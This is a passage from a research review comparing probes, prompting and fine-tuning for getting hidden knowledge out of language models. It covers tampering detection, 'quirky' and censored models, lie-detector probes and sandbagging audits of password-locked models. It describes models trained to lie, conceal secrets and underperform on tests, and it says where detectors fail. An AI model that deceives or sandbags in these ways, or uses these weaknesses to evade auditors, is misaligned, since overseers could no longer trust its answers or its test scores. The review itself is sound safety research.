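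These methods may elicit knowledge that the model learned during fine-tuning, rather than knowledge it had from the start. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the model still predicted the combined measurement almost as well (an AUROC of 0.94 instead of 0.96), and the scores for detecting tampering were similar. The model therefore seems to have learned most of what it needed from the 25,000 programs, and little from its pre-training on code. Fine-tuning did not reward the model for reporting this knowledge, but the probes still recovered it.

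The better probes did, however, work about as well on kinds of action that were absent from training. Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing also stayed accurate as the proportion of fake positives varied widely, although PACE did better when fakes greatly outnumbered real positives. A practical detector also needs a threshold, which the researchers could set without true answers by modelling the scores as two overlapping bell curves. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

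All of this depends on having several measurements that are reliable unless something interferes with them. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up from the same group, cites this extra structure as a reason to expect more success than with faulty labels in general. For many tasks, such as judging whether a research plan is good, it isn't obvious what the independent measurements would be. The datasets were also fixed in advance, so the methods were never tested against an AI system that was learning to avoid detection.

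### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately fine-tuned models to make systematic errors, then tested whether probes could still find the right answers. A "quirky" model learns to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob thinks the first digit of every sum is one higher than it should be, so he accepts 13 + 25 = 48 and rejects 13 + 25 = 38. In another dataset, he calls a city the capital of its region if it is the largest city there.

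They created 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight base models on each, which gave 96 quirky models. The base models ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and included Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They called the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard", judging difficulty by measures such as the size of the numbers in a sum.

The most demanding test was to train probes on Alice's easy questions and apply them to Bob's hard ones. This combines two changes a developer might face, since the probe moves to questions that are too hard to check and to a context where the model's output is untrustworthy. The score is again the performance gap recovered (PGR), this time calculated from AUROC.

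The ceiling, an average AUROC of 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The floor, 0.53, comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. Both probes use the last layer, so they roughly represent what the model outputs for each character. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, so it recovered about three-quarters of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

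| Linear probe, trained on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% |
| Main direction of difference between contrast pairs | 54% |

A difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones. The last two probes in the table use labels only to decide which way along their direction means "true".

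Without the jump in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between Alice's and Bob's contexts. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's contexts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. Training the models to answer wrongly for Bob changed their outputs but barely affected how well a linear probe could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on review sentiment, but only 40% on SciQ, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage. On the capitals and authors datasets, the floor and ceiling were so close together that the percentages mean little.

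The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's contexts, while some on later layers switched to Bob's answers along with the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that achieved 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing, measured on Alice's easy questions. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so if the best layer reaches 0.90, they take the first one that reaches 0.88. A developer could apply this rule without labels from the untrustworthy context. The difference between layers is another reason for caution about comparisons that probe only the last layer, such as the one by Kapoor and colleagues.

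These probes were trained on correct labels, an important advantage over the methods in the vault experiment. When Mallen and colleagues instead trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts and applied them in Alice's, the probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers, so again they didn't simply follow the model's output. A probe can evidently learn a systematic error from its labels just as a fine-tuned model can. Training on all the data without labels didn't avoid the problem either. Contrast-consistent search recovered 15% of the gap when its training examples included Bob's, down from 54%.

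### The missing fine-tuned baseline

Mallen and colleagues compared only linear probes for getting the truth out of the quirky models, which they made using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Leaving out the largest model, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap in models made with LoRA and 69% in models made with full fine-tuning. These results show that a probe can recover knowledge a model has learned not to output, but they don't show that fine-tuning would have failed to recover it.

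The obvious baseline is to fine-tune the quirky model on the same easy questions from Alice and then ask it Bob's hard ones. If the question format stayed the same, this would probably do nothing, because the model already answers Alice correctly and the training would not push it to answer Bob differently. A fairer version would give the model a new output layer, or a new question such as "Is this statement actually true?", and train it with LoRA. Like the probe, the fine-tuned model could then learn to report either the truth or what the original model would have answered, since the two are the same for Alice.

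It is hard to guess whether a fine-tuned model would learn to give the correct answers or Bob's. Fine-tuning could be at a disadvantage because it normally reads the answer from the last layer, where Bob's errors are more prominent. But it could also change the later layers so that they pass on the correct answer from the middle ones. If the fine-tuned model matched the probe on Bob's hard questions, quirky models would be another case where a little training is enough to elicit what a model knows. If it kept giving Bob's answers, quirky models would be much better evidence for probing than they are now.

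One baseline that needs no training is to replace "Bob" with "Alice" in the prompt. This should bring back the correct answers, because the models were made to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice". It wouldn't help a developer who didn't know what triggered the errors, but it shows how artificial the setting is.

### Later uses of quirky models

Another approach is to flag when a model's output shouldn't be trusted, rather than recover the right answer. Mallen and colleagues did this by measuring how far a question's probe scores were from those for Alice's easy questions, after allowing for the normal spread of those scores. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, although a detector could get a perfect score from the presence of the word "Bob" alone.

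EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, later made the test harder by using many different names for each character and testing on names that weren't in the detector's training data. In Mistral 7B, the best average AUROC on this harder test was 0.87 for detectors trained only on trusted examples and 0.94 for detectors that also used the unlabelled test questions as a batch. The best detectors were nearly perfect on most datasets, but every method had trouble with SciQ and sentiment.

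Neither benchmark seems to have been used much since. The clearest recent example is *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which reports 83.1% accuracy on quirky versions of Llama-3-8B with a method that finds relevant features in the activations and then strengthens them. It reports 76.8% for contrast-consistent search and 71.3% for a linear probe, which reverses the order that Mallen and colleagues found, and includes no fine-tuned baseline.

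These figures deserve little weight. The six accuracies that Park and colleagues list for their method across all their tests average 83.4%, not the 84.7% in their summary. A more basic problem is that their algorithm takes the correct answer to each question as an input. It looks for features that make that answer more probable, pushes the activations in that direction and then checks whether the model gives the answer. As described, the method can be used only on questions whose answers are already known.

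## Models trained to withhold what they know

The quirky models in the previous section gave wrong answers when a prompt contained a certain name, but nobody trained them to keep a secret. Other researchers have trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it, or to do badly on tests they could pass. Some developers also train their public models to avoid or distort certain subjects.

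If a researcher fine-tunes a model on the facts it is hiding, a correct answer afterwards may only show that the fine-tuning taught the model those facts. An auditor who already had the facts also wouldn't need to elicit them. For a fairer baseline, several studies use honesty fine-tuning, which trains a model on general examples of truthful answering that don't contain the concealed facts. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) similarly lets every method it tests learn from labelled data on unrelated subjects, but not from labels or demonstrations that require understanding the test questions.

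Auditors may want a model to answer truthfully, or they may want to detect that an answer it has already given is false. Methods rank differently on these two tasks. Detection also has a narrower use, because a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, as Anthropic notes in a post on lie detectors.

### Getting a truthful answer

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal what it says. The third gives advice that fits the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller language model acts as the auditor and tries to guess the secret from the output of an elicitation technique.

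Some techniques read the model's activations. The logit lens, for example, takes the activations at a middle layer and applies the matrix $W$ that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. If the model is computing something about women while it denies knowing the user's gender, words such as "she" may score highly at that layer. Other techniques only control the text. The most effective ones supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into more interpretable features) also consistently helped the auditor, but less.

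This result is useful evidence against the assumption that finding hidden knowledge requires looking inside the model. But the techniques Cywiński and colleagues describe don't include fine-tuning, so their study can't show how either group of techniques compares with it.

Wang and colleagues did include fine-tuning, and one of their five settings is a version of the encoded-instruction model built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the other four, a model

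- follows a system prompt that gives it a role and a reason to lie,
- hides a goal that earlier training gave it,
- gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want to misuse the answer, or
- solves maths problems properly only when the prompt contains a password.

The models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. The best version of honesty fine-tuning, which used examples of the model responding honestly to prompts that encourage deception, raised this to 52%. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Steering, which adds an "honesty" direction to the activations as the model writes, did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the activations also did worse than both.

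The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the test questions, so it can't have taught the models the answers. However, some of the gain may not reflect greater honesty. In the misuse setting, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that Claude answered correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly when the prompt implied harm. Claude's honesty there therefore started at 0%, and any change in its answers could only raise it. If every question has two options, like the published example, and the five settings count equally, random guessing would score 50% in this setting and add 10 points to the average.

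### Censored models

It may be easier or harder to elicit knowledge from models that researchers train to lie than from models that withhold information for other reasons. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used open models from Chinese developers that already conceal information. These models often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, or answer them falsely. They also sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information.

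The test has 90 questions on 12 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, produced over 1,500 facts for the test, and Gemini 3 Flash checked them. Gemini 3 Flash also gave each response an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Casademunt and colleagues used ten additional questions to choose the settings for each method.

| Honesty score | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
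|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Opening words of the reply supplied | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | 55.2 | 26.1 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompt (16 examples) | 66.1 | 25.8 |
| Sampling without the chat template | 62.9 | 34.8 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 40.2 |
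| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Sampling without the chat template did well on both models. This method puts the question in an ordinary document for the model to continue, instead of in a message to an assistant. Honesty fine-tuning was the best method on the smaller model but one of the weakest on the larger one, where a few-shot prompt beat it by 14 points.

The gap on the smaller model is wider when an auditor can ask the same question repeatedly. Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten responses and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The 8-billion-parameter model revealed 26.5% of the facts with no intervention, 73.2% after fine-tuning, 60.9% when sampled without the template and 49.7% with few-shot prompts. The 32-billion-parameter model revealed 68.8% with no intervention, 77.3% after fine-tuning and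 about 85% to 86% with the strongest methods.

Fine-tuning may have helped the smaller model much more because of where the training data came from. For both models, the honest answers in the chosen dataset came from Qwen3-32B. The 32-billion-parameter model was therefore learning from its own text, while the smaller model was learning from a related model that was much more honest to begin with. After training, the smaller model scored 40.2, close to the larger one's original 42.8. Casademunt and colleagues don't test this explanation, and stronger censorship or lower general ability in the smaller model could matter too.

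The comparison isn't matched, because fine-tuning used up to 5,000 examples of a model admitting or denying deception, while the few-shot prompt contained 16 correctly answered questions from TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning was also at a slight disadvantage because its dataset, learning rate and number of passes were chosen using only ten questions. There were about a dozen candidate datasets alone, so the chosen combination may have scored best by luck.

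Two control experiments show that not all of these gains come from encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with random chat exchanges also raised the honesty score notably, so much of the benefit of few-shot prompting may come from the length of the conversation. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the models' censorship training becomes less effective after several turns. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, also made the models more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when DeepSeek, another censored model, rewrote the Alpaca answers. The paper describes the effect of the rewritten answers as a fall in one place and as roughly no change in another. Further training therefore doesn't automatically remove censorship, and something in the original answers must have helped.

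None of the fine-tuning data behind the main results covered the censored subjects, so most of the extra facts must have come from the models, though a few may be guesses. A model that expects a critical answer about a policy can guess that the policy restricted a language or a religion, but it can't guess people's names or the symbols that protesters used.

The two best prompting methods carried over to much larger models:

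| Honesty score | No intervention | Few-shot prompt | Without the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 50.5 | 75.6 |

Casademunt and colleagues write that the two methods performed very similarly on the large models, but their scores on Qwen3.5 differ by 25 points. Few-shot prompts raised MiniMax-M2.5's score from 26.9 to 74.6. The researchers left out fine-tuning on these models because they were too large for the team to train, so there is no fine-tuning baseline for the models most like current ones.

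Prompting is evidently a strong alternative to fine-tuning here, more so than in the tests on ordinary questions. An auditor who compared a new interpretability method only with honesty fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B would be using one of the weaker baselines available.

### Recognising a false answer

The simplest way to detect a model's lies is to ask the model whether its earlier statements were truthful. In the study by Wang and colleagues, this gave an average AUROC of 0.82 and worked even on lies that the model had been fine-tuned to tell. Asking a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty raised the AUROC to 0.88. Truth probes did worse than both methods.

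Casademunt and colleagues asked the model about its own answers in two ways. In *classification*, the model judged its answer as though another model had written it. In *confession*, they followed up by asking the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate. They also trained a linear probe on 306 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the assistant makes the same statement twice, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate.

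The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of truthful answers not flagged. Classification by the 32-billion-parameter model scores (80.9 + 91.7) / 2 = 86.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Detector | 32B: lies flagged | 32B: truthful answers flagged | 32B: balanced accuracy | 8B: lies flagged | 8B: truthful answers flagged | 8B: balanced accuracy |
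|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Confession | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Classification after honesty fine-tuning | 84.3% | 24.8% | 79.8% | 94.3% | 22.6% | 85.8% |
| Confession after honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 55.1% | 61.1% | 76.1% | 50.0% | 63.1% |
| Linear probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
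| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |

On the larger model, plain classification clearly did best and came within 6 points of the uncensored model. Honesty fine-tuning made it worse, mostly by tripling the share of truthful answers it flagged as deceptive. This makes sense if the training data reward admitting to deception, because a model can then learn to admit to it even when it told the truth.

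On the smaller model, the probe, plain classification and fine-tuned classification perform too similarly to rank. Nearly all the percentages for truthful answers are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that the model gave only about 31 clearly truthful answers. If so, plain classification wrongly flagged nine of them and fine-tuned classification flagged seven, so the apparent improvement from fine-tuning is a difference of only two answers.

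The probe's poor result on the larger model may be partly due to its threshold. Casademunt and colleagues describe setting the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, but it flagged 43% of truthful answers about censored subjects. It also detected more lies than classification did. An AUROC for each detector on the same answers would show how much of the difference comes from the threshold, as it did for the logic problems when a small Qwen3 model marked them all as valid.

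Both studies took a model trained to be honest and asked it to judge answers, which is a different skill from being honest. Neither fine-tuned a model to detect lies. The obvious baseline would be to train the model with LoRA on the probe's training data to sort true statements from false ones, as Kapoor and colleagues did with graded answers. Casademunt and colleagues leave direct training for lie detection to future work.

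The probe's 306 pairs would make poor training data for that baseline, though. Both versions in a pair contain the same statement, so a classifier can tell them apart from the instruction alone. A fine-tuned model would easily learn this shortcut, and a probe may use it too.

### What lie-detecting probes respond to

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes for shortcuts of this kind. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models questions with known answers, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The models answered once as a normal assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 responses and 15 roles.

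In the easier test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. In the harder test, the true and false answers both followed the prompt for the role.

In a further test, the probe compared a correct answer that broke an instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. The model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers compared were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

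| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the role's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
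| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All of these probes score well in the first column, but two of them do worse than guessing in the second. In the last column, all the earlier probes in the table rank the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one most of the time, so they seem to have learned a good deal about whether the model is following instructions. The only earlier probe that did well on this test had an AUROC of 0.196 on the easiest one, which means its scores there are mostly reversed.

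The probe in the bottom row is the study's own. Its training data include questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the true answer differs from the one the model was told to give. Its perfect score on the last test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.976 is more impressive because the probe had no training on role-play.

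A method that does well on several tests may still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly when the researchers set truth against obedience, the likelihood of the answer and a character's private beliefs, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers shared the role's prompt. Something other than those three factors must have caused the failure.

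The probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest has nearly the same design as the one Casademunt and colleagues used. Its drop from 0.862 to 0.438 is a reason to control for instruction detection in their probe before treating that probe's score as evidence of an internal record of the truth. The drop doesn't mean that their probe was detecting instructions in the censored models, where all the answers came from ordinary questions.

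von Klinski and colleagues compared only linear probes. The differences came mostly from the training data, so fine-tuning on the same data could go wrong in the same ways, or in worse ones, since it has more capacity to learn a shortcut. Fine-tuning on the data for their new probe would be a good matched comparison. The study also counts any statement that contradicts the normal assistant's answer as a lie, even when the model is openly playing a part. Its results show which signals probes follow, but role-play on request isn't the same as concealment.

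### Uncovering hidden abilities

A model can also withhold an ability by doing worse on a test than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This matters because developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, assigned one team to hide models' abilities and another to find them.

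The hiding team produced five fine-tuned models. Two, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, were sandbaggers, which scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password. The other three were not sandbaggers, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models without training them. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used deception probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging and missing one of the two that were. The probes gave the right signal on one sandbagger but also reacted to the models' odd habits, so the auditors couldn't tell which signals to trust.

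They then had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations of each test from a stronger model. This time they found the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They would have got two right by calling every model a sandbagger, and three by calling none of them sandbaggers.

However, the training succeeded as elicitation. A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagger. One example can't teach a model much about a subject, so the models must already have had the ability, and the password independently confirmed this. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging in the short term.

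Fine-tuning was a poor detector because the scores of innocent models sometimes rose too. If a model's score goes from 55% to 65% after training on one demonstration, the model might have been withholding knowledge, or the example might have shown it the expected format. The training might also have undone harmless damage from earlier fine-tuning, since the rules let innocent models score up to 5 points below the original Llama model. A developer who only needs to know what the model can do may not care why the score rose, but an auditor checking for withheld knowledge has to compare the rise with the rise in similar models known to be innocent.

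The demonstration also had to come from a test on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tests didn't work, and neither did training the model not to refuse requests. A sandbagging model can hide one ability and show others, and training on the abilities it shows doesn't penalise it for underperforming on the hidden one. Honesty fine-tuning also uses examples from other tasks, which limits how well it can be expected to work. Wang and colleagues found that it improved the maths performance of their password-locked Claude model, but no opposing team had designed that model to resist elicitation.

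The best baseline for sandbagging is ordinary fine-tuning on a handful of correct answers. This is practical for most tests of dangerous abilities, because the testers have the answers. It can't be used for questions that nobody can answer, which is where honesty fine-tuning and probes trained on other subjects would be most useful.

### Whether these models are a fair test

Most of the models above are *model organisms*, which researchers deliberately trained to have a flaw. The researchers therefore know what each model is withholding, but the training may leave traces that wouldn't appear in a model that learned to withhold knowledge during ordinary training.

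Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 model organisms. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j} \right)$$

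Here $i$ is the index of the text, $j$ is the position of the token, and both activation vectors come from the middle layer. When the researchers translated the average into words, 20% to 80% of the most prominent words were relevant to the training data. The average should contain little information about the model's special subject if fine-tuning affected the model only when that subject came up. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the words for its average difference included "cat" and "kitty".

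A GPT-5 agent then tried to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the general aim for 91% of the models when given the activation differences and up to five exchanges with them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Traces this strong could make methods that read activations look more effective than they would be on a real secret. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of unrelated and fine-tuning documents, the agents' average grades were no higher than the level for roughly identifying the subject. One small Llama model also absorbed its false facts less well when its training data were diluted. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

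Cywiński and colleagues took this precaution with two of their three kinds of model, adding ten times as much unrelated chat data. They didn't do so for the model with the encoded instruction, which had a larger and more varied training set. Any remaining traces should have helped the methods that read activations, but they still came second. The bias therefore doesn't undermine the main conclusion, although it could explain some of the white-box methods' smaller gains.

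Fine-tuning may also have an advantage on narrowly trained models, because a behaviour learned from a short round of fine-tuning may be easy to remove with another. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models could be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals of their own. The mixed results on censored models, which learned to conceal information from their developers' own training, fit this concern. Honesty fine-tuning left the 32-billion-parameter model well short of the uncensored reference, although every other method also fell short.

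It is also unclear whether model organisms know that what they say is false. A model trained to make a false claim might come to believe it, or might produce it as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?* (2026), report that existing model organisms often don't believe the opposite of what they claim, which makes earlier lie-detection results hard to interpret, whether positive or negative. For example, if a probe detects no lie, the probe may be bad or the model may not be lying.

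Wang and colleagues discuss this problem for their password-locked model. When they had it write the user's next message, the simulated user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the right ones. Used as a lie detector, this method has a balanced accuracy of only 68.5%. Asking the model directly whether a solution was false worked better, with an AUROC of 0.87. This suggests that the model could usually recognise the errors, although recognising a mistake on review is easier than knowing about it while writing.

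Censored models avoid the artificial training but don't remove this doubt. They were probably trained on both the official and critical accounts of an event, so an occasional correct answer shows that the model can produce the critical account but doesn't establish that it treats the official one as false.

Cooney and colleagues offer a more direct solution with 13 model organisms that reason before they answer and whose written reasoning confirms what they believe. Wang and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Casademunt and colleagues published their comparisons before these models came out, so they ranked fine-tuning, prompting and probing on models whose beliefs are harder to confirm.
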